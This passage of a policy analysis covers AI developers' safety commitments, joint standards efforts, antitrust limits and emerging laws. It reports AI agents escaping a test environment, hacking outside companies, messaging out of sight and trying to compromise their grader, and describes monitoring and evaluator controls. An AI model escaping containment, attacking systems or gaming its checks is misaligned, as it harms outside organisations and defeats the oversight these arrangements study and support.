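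It is less clear that a lone pause would be useless. In Gan's model of the race, a catastrophe became somewhat less likely even when only one developer slowed down. But the model assumes that all developers put equal effort into safety, whereas Anthropic argues that the most careful one would be dropping out. Withdrawing a promise openly can also be more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it under pressure. Outsiders can check the risk reports every few months, while they could have tested the old promise only in an emergency.

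Companies seem to have copied the exceptions in each other's safety policies as well as the rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has also in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its policy, and Meta has retreated from its own. One of the reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's decision probably influenced other companies, because it had started the practice of adopting such policies, but OpenAI had added its clause ten months earlier.

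It is debatable whether any of this breaks the Seoul commitments. The signatories agreed not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. But they may change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The commitments are very hard to violate because each company can revise its own obligations.

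By mid-2026 both companies said they supported having the option to slow or pause development, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. Amodei also wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. That promise is stronger than the one in Anthropic's policy, but it leaves the judgement entirely to the company.

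### How much changed inside the companies

Companies have adopted the form of these policies much faster than their substance. Twelve companies wrote one, and eight of those included conditions for halting development. According to the institute, at least four of the eight have since weakened or withdrawn their promises to pause. These four also received the best grades for their policies. The elements that survived best are those that place little burden on companies or that companies would want anyway.

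Some of the safety work is real. The leading developers run detailed tests for dangerous capabilities and publish many of the results, including some that embarrass them. In April 2026, less than two months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic limited access to its most capable model, Mythos, to a small group of trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. A company can evidently hold back a product without having promised to. Anthropic also had business reasons to be careful, since a wave of cyberattacks using its model would have brought lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny.

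It is hard to tell how much of this testing the policies caused. Mowshowitz says it would be insane for a major developer not to test its models before release, so some of the testing would have happened without them. As with nuclear operators, there is no comparison group, because nearly all the leading Western developers adopted policies within two years. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report what they did about a commitment six months after making it, so that outsiders can judge whether anything changed.

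Even a company that follows its policy exactly may become less safe over time. Barkett and colleagues describe how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe landing made the damage seem more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was dangerous. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are likely to treat each release without a disaster as evidence that the next will be safe, though they base this on historical comparisons, not data from AI companies. Frequent policy revisions make this drift harder to notice. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026, and a reader has to compare them line by line to find out whether a requirement has become weaker.

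The most recent practice to spread this way is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September 2026, OpenAI soon did the same, and the White House Accord recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. By November, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic and OpenAI had both let evaluators in, but neither was giving them the full access it had promised, largely because each had trade secrets to protect.

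## Joint pledges, a shared standards body and competition law

A developer can change a safety policy it wrote itself. If several developers signed the same rules and let the same outsiders check their compliance, no company could loosen the rules alone. Since 2023, the leading American developers have founded a forum, tested each other's models, planned a standards body and signed an accord at the White House. None of these arrangements can yet make a company hold back a model, and competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

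### The Frontier Model Forum and a joint experiment

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum funds safety research and publishes advice on testing. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats, security flaws and worrying new capabilities in their models. Unlike the nuclear operators, Forum members don't inspect or rate one another.

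AI developers cooperate most easily when taking part protects their own business. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese groups that copied their technology. None of the three had to give up an advantage over the other two.

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Each company switched off some of its usual safeguards for the other, so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, up to 70 percent of the time in some tests, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

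The experiment showed that competitors can test each other's models without revealing how they train them. But the models were already on sale, so a bad result could not delay their release, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had to fix what the other found. Soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service.

### The Hugging Face breach and the call to slow down

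In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit security flaws. About 1,200 of the agents escaped the closed test environment, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

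Other developers then disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta reported a breach in August. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google reported in September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The incidents gave developers a shared problem, as Three Mile Island had given nuclear operators. Google's four-month delay also suggests that developers won't reliably report such incidents unless required to.

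On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive responded with a proposal for the whole industry, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He feared that a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wanted developers to keep training models but improve them more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. He argued that an extra year or two would be useful now because current models are capable enough to show what goes wrong, whereas those of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from.

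His plan has three steps. First, developers let in embedded evaluators, as Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to do. Developers in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators are supposed to check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside some banks. They matter most for the second step, because from inside the company they can see whether it is keeping to an agreed pace. They can also confirm to competitors that the company is complying without revealing its research. Unlike bank supervisors, though, the evaluators have no regulator to back them. If a developer shut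 them out of a meeting, they could protest or resign, but nobody could fine the company.

The heads of OpenAI and xAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, publicly supported Amodei's essay on the day he published it. Their support committed them to very little, because the essay set no speed limit, date or threshold.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Hassabis had made his own proposal in July. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that he wanted a US-backed standards body, either a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs to set rules for its members. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

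Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now planning such a body without government oversight, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported the plan on 24 September, citing people familiar with it who said the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No reliable report has since confirmed a launch.

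The three companies had first wanted to build a regulator with the government. The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

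SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and certify auditors. It would also specify how developers should keep the promises they have already made. This could be its most useful task, because the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds and change them.

The planners have not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some planners think it lacks the resources to do enough. The planners also have not decided who can join. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, although SAFA could cover their models later if those models became capable enough. SAFA would decide which models need an evaluation, so its founders could end up making that decision for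 their rivals.

The proposed Standards Authority's powers are even less clear. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out how it would enforce its rules. FINRA's power comes from the law. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine them or bar their staff from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules.

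A developer that disliked a SAFA ruling could resign and go on selling its models. Because membership is voluntary, expulsion would be a very weak penalty. It would be a stronger one if cloud companies, insurers or government buyers asked for SAFA's approval.

### Four layers of control in the White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

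1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. It looks especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for models that hack into systems on their own.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
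4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

If all this works, directors will hear about warnings even when engineers or managers would rather ignore them. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not choose a common auditor or a common way of testing, so one company's auditor could try to break its safeguards while another's only checks that the right documents exist. In the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, outside audits of management systems made little difference.

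The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". This is probably why Meta and Nvidia could sign it after opposing an executive order on the same subject. The companies promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text leaves open whether the measures could become law. Those meetings could give SAFA's planners a way to reach companies outside the original three.

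### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic made a larger sacrifice on its own. On 30 November Amodei announced in his second essay on the subject that the company would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is substantial.

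Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security research immediately. The wait addresses the danger that AI systems will speed up the development of their successors so much that people can't check the new systems in time. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days.

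How much a wait slows research depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic released new models on 22 September and 9 November, 48 days apart. If it finished one frontier model every 48 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research 29 percent of the time, though researchers could still use the previous one. With a 60-day wait, researchers would always be at least one model behind.

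Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can see when training starts. The company also decides for itself what counts as safety research. It kept releasing products, and it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in a document for investors on 26 October, before its shares began trading in November. The post still accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

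A listed company that lied to investors about a delay could face lawsuits, which is an unusual way to enforce a safety pledge. But securities law would punish only the lie, so Anthropic could still shorten the delay if it told investors that it had done so.

The table compares these arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the company has to do | Who checks | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Share some information about risks | Nobody outside the membership | No fine |
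| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) | Give outsiders ongoing access | The evaluators | Bad publicity |
| White House Accord (2026) | Set up four layers of control | An outside auditor, with no common method | Bad publicity |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Undecided | Perhaps SAFA or auditors it certifies | Undecided |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait (2026) | Train later and keep new models out of capability research for two weeks | Anthropic, and evaluators if it gives them access | Bad publicity, or lawsuits if it misled investors |

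### Safety rules as protection from competitors

Some critics think the real purpose of these efforts is to keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gets regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Rules that look neutral can still keep competitors out. Suppose a safety standard costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 percent of it on the standard, but a start-up with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 percent.

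Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replies that Clark and Amodei sincerely believe what they say about the risks. He is probably right, but sincere people can also write rules that suit them. The policies they ask for are more informative. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause even if they obey the rules. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite on both points. However, a slowdown that applied to everyone would help today's leaders keep their lead.

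Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, is similarly suspicious of how developers write the rules, and argued that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not do so under a waiver from competition law. Cohere competes with those companies, so it has an interest in the outcome too. But his objection would apply to SAFA even if all its founders had good motives, because they would still know much more about their own models than about anyone else's. An exemption for developers below a certain level of capability would protect most start-ups from the cost, but not a small company that built a very capable model.

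Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects any industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products. Like the earlier argument that unsafe products hurt their makers, his position is reasonable for defects that customers notice but much weaker for rare disasters.

Zvi Mowshowitz worries, by contrast, that the proposals would demand too little. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that a reluctant developer couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for California's SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy. He also doubts that mandatory tests would change much unless a bad result had consequences.

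### What American law lets rivals agree on

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, such as those between competitors to fix prices or to produce less. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. A safety agreement has a real chance of being upheld under the rule of reason, but almost none if a court treats it as illegal in itself.

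Customers who win such a case receive three times their damages, and each company in the agreement can be liable for the whole amount. If 20 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a court decides that an agreement made their subscriptions worth 10 percent less, the damages would be $40 million a month, tripled to $120 million. The risk of such a judgment raises the cost of joining a common standard, which is C in the adoption condition.

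Agreeing on a standard is nevertheless usually legal, even though every standard excludes something. The Supreme Court clarified the limits in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* in 1988. The case concerned the National Electrical Code, a private safety standard that many states and cities copy into law. Indian Head made plastic tubing for electrical wires and asked the association that publishes the code to approve the tubing. An expert panel agreed, but the proposal still needed a vote at the association's 1980 annual meeting. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid their expenses. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

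Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel tubing, argued that the law protected it because companies may jointly lobby the government, and governments would adopt the code. The court disagreed, because packing the meeting of a private association whose members had money at stake was not the same as petitioning a legislature. The justices accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition, as long as they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps interested companies from biasing the result.

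SAFA could easily face a similar dispute. Its founders might, for example, require every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. They would have a good safety reason, because a developer may discover a danger late. But open-weight developers couldn't comply, since they can't recall copies already downloaded. None of SAFA's three founders depends mainly on open-weight models. An excluded competitor would have a strong complaint if the founders had written the rule in private, and a weaker one if independent experts had recommended it after hearing from open-weight developers.

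Congress gave standards bodies some protection from antitrust law in the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work, and a body that notifies the authorities in time owes only actual damages, not triple damages, if it loses an antitrust case. To qualify, it must use open and balanced procedures, decide by consensus and allow appeals. A closed group of three companies would not qualify. The act does not protect the companies that take part in a standards body, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could still owe triple damages.

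The 1969 case against the four largest American carmakers shows how a joint safety effort can delay safety improvements. A 1960 California law required new cars to carry exhaust-cleaning equipment once the state had approved at least two suitable devices. The carmakers were developing pollution controls together and sharing the patents. In 1964, California approved four devices from outside manufacturers, and the carmakers then announced that they could fit their own to 1966 models, a year earlier than they had said was possible. The Justice Department sued them in January 1969, accusing them of agreeing not to compete in this field and of delaying the equipment. The companies settled that autumn without admitting guilt, and promised not to make agreements to hold back pollution controls.

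Amodei's proposal would slow the dangerous technology itself, whereas the carmakers allegedly slowed the remedy. But a shared AI standard could still work like the carmakers' agreement if developers treated it as a maximum. If they all agreed to run SAFA's tests and no others, a company that invented a better test would have no reason to use it, and regulators might conclude that nothing better existed. Developers can reduce this risk by letting every member exceed the standard.

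### Agreeing on tests and agreeing on pace

Suppose five developers agree to run the same test before each release, and five others agree simply to wait 30 days. If the test also takes 30 days at first, both agreements cause the same delay. But a developer in the first group that automates the test can finish in ten days and release its model earlier, so the companies in that group still compete on speed. No improvement lets a developer in the second group release earlier. A court is therefore much more likely to see the second agreement as a plain restriction of output.

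Many useful agreements fall between these two. Holland & Knight describe a possible rule under which a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass specified alignment checks before anyone develops or deploys it further. This looks like a product standard, since a developer can meet it by making the model safer, but it would work as a ban on further development if nobody knew how to pass the checks. A court would probably ask whether the threshold reflected evidence about danger and whether a company could realistically pass the checks.

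A safety motive doesn't exempt an agreement between competitors from competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering could be unsafe. The court refused to consider the argument that competition itself was harmful and left such judgements to Congress. AI developers who agreed to slow down together would be relying on a very similar argument.

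Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (which makes xAI's models) and Google on 18 September, arguing that competitors may not decide "among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States, who they say would get less for their money if the models improved more slowly. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*) or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

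The plaintiffs have to show that the companies made an agreement. Their main evidence is the public support for Amodei's essay on 12 September, but Elon Musk's reply was only "Dario is right", which is not a promise to train models more slowly. They also cite a July statement by senior employees of several developers about the pressure not to slow down alone. In that statement, the employees asked the government to act, which companies may legally do together.

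Proving harm may be just as difficult. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers would similarly have to show which better models they had missed. As of 8 November, Legal 500 had mentioned no ruling in the AI case. Based on public information, the claim looks weak, but it would be much stronger if the companies now signed an agreement with dates or limits on training.

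### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver to talk to them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also wrote that developers do not need to wait for an exemption to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

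Federal officials were cool towards the request. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought that existing law left enough room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

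Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate sharing safety information from agreeing on the pace of development. In 2014 the two federal agencies said that companies could normally share technical information about cyber threats. Warnings about a dangerous flaw in a model, or about a way to bypass its safeguards, are very similar. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* concludes that the 2014 statement is a useful template for sharing information about threats but doesn't necessarily cover agreements on release dates, capabilities or the speed of development. So developers may be free to discuss safety now, as Lehane says, and still need the government's help to agree on a slowdown, as Amodei says.

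Developers could get more certainty about the easier cases by asking the Justice Department to review a plan in advance and state whether it intends to sue. They lack broader guidance because the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. Neither the department's statement nor new guidelines would bind private plaintiffs, who could still sue, as the four subscribers did.

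The president's signature on the White House Accord doesn't give companies much legal protection either. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court ruled that informal approval gave them no immunity. Real protection has to come from a statute. Congress could pass a new one, or the government could try to use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Act in 2020 so that competitors could coordinate medical supplies. It is uncertain whether the Act could cover a slowdown in AI, since Congress wrote it mainly to increase supplies in an emergency.

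Competition law also discourages the kind of promise that would work best. In the repeated game described earlier, each developer keeps to a standard as long as the others do. A chief executive who says "we will slow down if our rivals do" is making this kind of promise, but may also be inviting them into an illegal agreement. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with investors to tell a rival how they could end their price war. An unconditional delay like Anthropic's is legally much safer, but it gives competitors no reason to follow and lets them catch up.

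Embedded evaluators create a smaller version of this problem. If the same organisation worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, it would know both companies' release plans. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a suit alleging that Atlantic City casino hotels coordinated room prices by giving confidential data to the same software company. Evaluators can avoid a similar accusation by reporting only whether each developer met the standard and keeping its schedule and methods from the others.

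A government-imposed limit on pace would avoid most of these difficulties. Developers may lobby together for such a limit, and they would not need a private agreement to obey it.

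## When a voluntary standard becomes law or crosses borders

When a voluntary standard becomes law, it binds everyone who does business where the law applies, not only the companies that agreed to it. An international standard can then spread the same rules to countries whose governments might not have written them. Standards for steam boilers and car seat belts went from voluntary to legally required in the twentieth century, and AI developers' safety policies have begun to become legal requirements too.

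### Why American states adopted one boiler code

Steam boilers powered American factories in the late nineteenth century, and they often exploded. About 100,000 were in service by 1890, typically at 80 pounds of pressure per square inch, up from 30 in 1850. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, an article from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), reports that more than 2,000 boilers exploded during the 1880s, or at least one in 500 each year on average. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* cites an insurer's count of 259 people killed and 555 injured in 1880 alone.

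Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* records that the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company developed voluntary boiler standards in 1888 and that the boilermakers' association adopted them a year later. But explosions continued, and in March 1905 one destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The state then created a five-man board to write boiler rules, which it published in 1908, according to ASME's *Engineering History*. Farm Collector reports that about 10,000 people came to see an Ohio plant wrecked by a boiler explosion in May 1910, and that the state drafted its own boiler laws the next year.

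ASME formed a committee in 1911 to write one boiler code for the whole country. Its members included boilermakers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors. The first edition was dated 1914 and published in 1915. Some manufacturers objected to its limits on pressure, and railway managers wanted different inspections. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer who worked in boiler manufacturing, accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company.

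State laws gave boilermakers a reason to want a common code. Before states regulated boilers, a maker could save money by using thinner steel. Once several states had their own rules, a maker who sold in all of them had to satisfy each state's inspectors separately. Brennan quotes a description of a boiler with 22 different stamps by C. E. Gorton, who led a society that campaigned for uniform boiler laws. Each state that switched to the ASME code spared makers one more stamp, so the code gained a compatibility benefit, V(n), that grew with the number of states using it.

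In 1916 ASME set up a committee of representatives from states and cities that had adopted its boiler code or were about to, according to its *Standards and Certification Chronology*. In 1919 state inspectors founded a National Board whose aim was "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". By 1924 the board had authorised 75 manufacturers to register boilers. According to ASME's history of the code, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province eventually wrote parts of it into law.

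Some of these laws also follow the code as it changes. The *2019 Missouri Revised Statutes* (2019) tell the state's boiler board to adopt ASME's code with the amendments ASME has approved. Engineers can therefore update the code, which had grown to more than 16,000 pages by 2001, to cover a new kind of weld without a vote by legislators. An AI law would need a similar arrangement even more, because models change much faster than boilers did, but the arrangement would also give a great deal of power to whoever wrote the standard.

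ACHR News' *boiler accident reports to err is human* reports 127 deaths from boilers and pressure vessels in North America over ten years around the end of the twentieth century, or fewer than 13 a year. Relative to population, that is less than a hundredth of the 1880 figure for the United States. The code does not account for all of this decline. Steel and welding improved, automatic controls replaced inattentive firemen, and factories switched from steam engines to electric motors. The two figures also come from different record-keepers. Still, the code brought better materials and methods to every new boiler sold in most of the country, including those from makers who would have preferred not to change.

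Nancy Leveson's paper comparing steam engines with software, reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021), argues that both industries put a powerful technology into wide use before engineers understood how it failed. The comparison seems limited for AI, though, because by 1914 engineers could calculate how much pressure a riveted seam would bear, and the boiler code could specify what makers should build. Nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI model is to behave dangerously, so an AI code would give lawmakers much less to copy into law.

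### The seat belt that drivers didn't wear

In 1959 Volvo began selling cars with a three-point seat belt, which crosses the lap and chest and fastens with one hand. Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had designed aircraft ejector seats, invented the belt. Volvo let other carmakers use the patent for free.

The open patent removed one cost of adopting the belt, but carmakers still had to pay for belts that few customers asked for, and most were slow to fit them. The US government required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars from 1968, but people still had to fasten them. In 1983, fifteen years later, only about 14 percent of Americans in the front seats wore them.

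Laws requiring people to wear seat belts changed this quickly. The Australian state of Victoria passed the first in 1970. In Britain, front-seat use rose from about 40 percent to more than 90 percent when a law took effect in 1983. New York passed the first American law in 1984, and most other states followed. National use reached 42 percent by 1987 and about 91 percent by 2024. New Hampshire still has no such law for adults, but roughly three quarters of people there wear belts, so habit and publicity must explain a good part of the American increase. Laws in other states probably helped create some of those habits.

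American safety officials estimate that a lap and shoulder belt reduces a front-seat occupant's risk of death by 45 percent. If people who wear belts crash as often as those who don't, the same belt design prevents about 6 percent of the deaths that would otherwise occur when 14 percent of people wear it, and about 41 percent when 91 percent do.

A seat belt mainly protects the person wearing it and takes a few seconds to fasten, yet six out of seven Americans didn't wear one when it wasn't required. AI safeguards often protect strangers and may take a developer months of work. Giving away a safe method would help competitors adopt it, as Volvo did with its seat belt patent, but the history of seat belts gives little reason to expect them to adopt it soon or use it consistently.

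### Europe turns safety policies into a legal duty

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe. Developers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't explain in detail how to meet these duties, so the European Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, which it published in July 2025.

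Under the code, a developer must write a safety and security framework before it puts a model on the market. The framework closely resembles the frontier safety policies that companies had already written for themselves. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists four risks the framework must cover: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The developer divides these risks into tiers according to what its models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimates when its models might reach the next tier. It also runs lighter tests at agreed points during development. The developer must report an incident within two days if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and within five days if it is a serious cybersecurity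 breach.

The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Mistral never published the safety policy it had promised in Seoul, but it accepted a similar duty when that duty was backed by law. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any part of the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

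Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the Act's duties bind them either way. A signatory can point to the code to show that it obeys the Act, while Meta, which did not sign, has to show this some other way. The guide *AI Act* (2025), by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, says signing should bring a presumption of compliance. That is probably too strong, because the Act reserves a formal presumption for a later set of official European standards. The firm also reports that the Commission has promised to examine companies outside the code more strictly. The reward for adopting the code is therefore less paperwork and fewer questions, a modest benefit that costs the EU almost nothing.

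The law itself provides a much larger penalty. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million. Just before these powers began, OpenAI published an account of how its practices match the code, as Daws (2026) reported on 31 July in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. At the end of August, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety measures. Such a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

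### American states and Australia

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Following them was previously voluntary. A developer can still replace a strict rule with a weaker one, as several companies did with their voluntary policies, but it must publish the new framework and explain the change.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Illinois has gone further with a law requiring outside audits. The chemical industry's experience suggests that the usefulness of such audits will depend largely on whether auditors examine how models behave or only how companies manage their paperwork. President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding them would generally take an act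 of Congress.

On 10 November 2026 Australia said it would create an AI safety regulator with the power to impose penalties. The announcement followed an incident in June, when an OpenAI model still in training got past its restrictions and broke into an Australian government health website. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it emailed a general address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

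Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists six duties proposed for frontier AI developers in Australia. Developers would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework, and respond to updated standards. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that the government also accepted a review's recommendations to consider criminal penalties, including a possible offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to stop its model from doing harm.

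Most of the details are undecided. The government has not said which companies the law would cover, what would count as a serious risk or when it would start. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement doesn't mention limits on how regulators could use what companies voluntarily report. Without such limits, a developer that discovers a minor incident may prefer not to report it.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | Shortest reporting deadline | Penalty |
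|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code as one way to comply | In force, with fines since August 2026 | 2 days | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force | 24 hours, if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Australian plan | Announced | "Rapidly" | "Significant", not yet specified |

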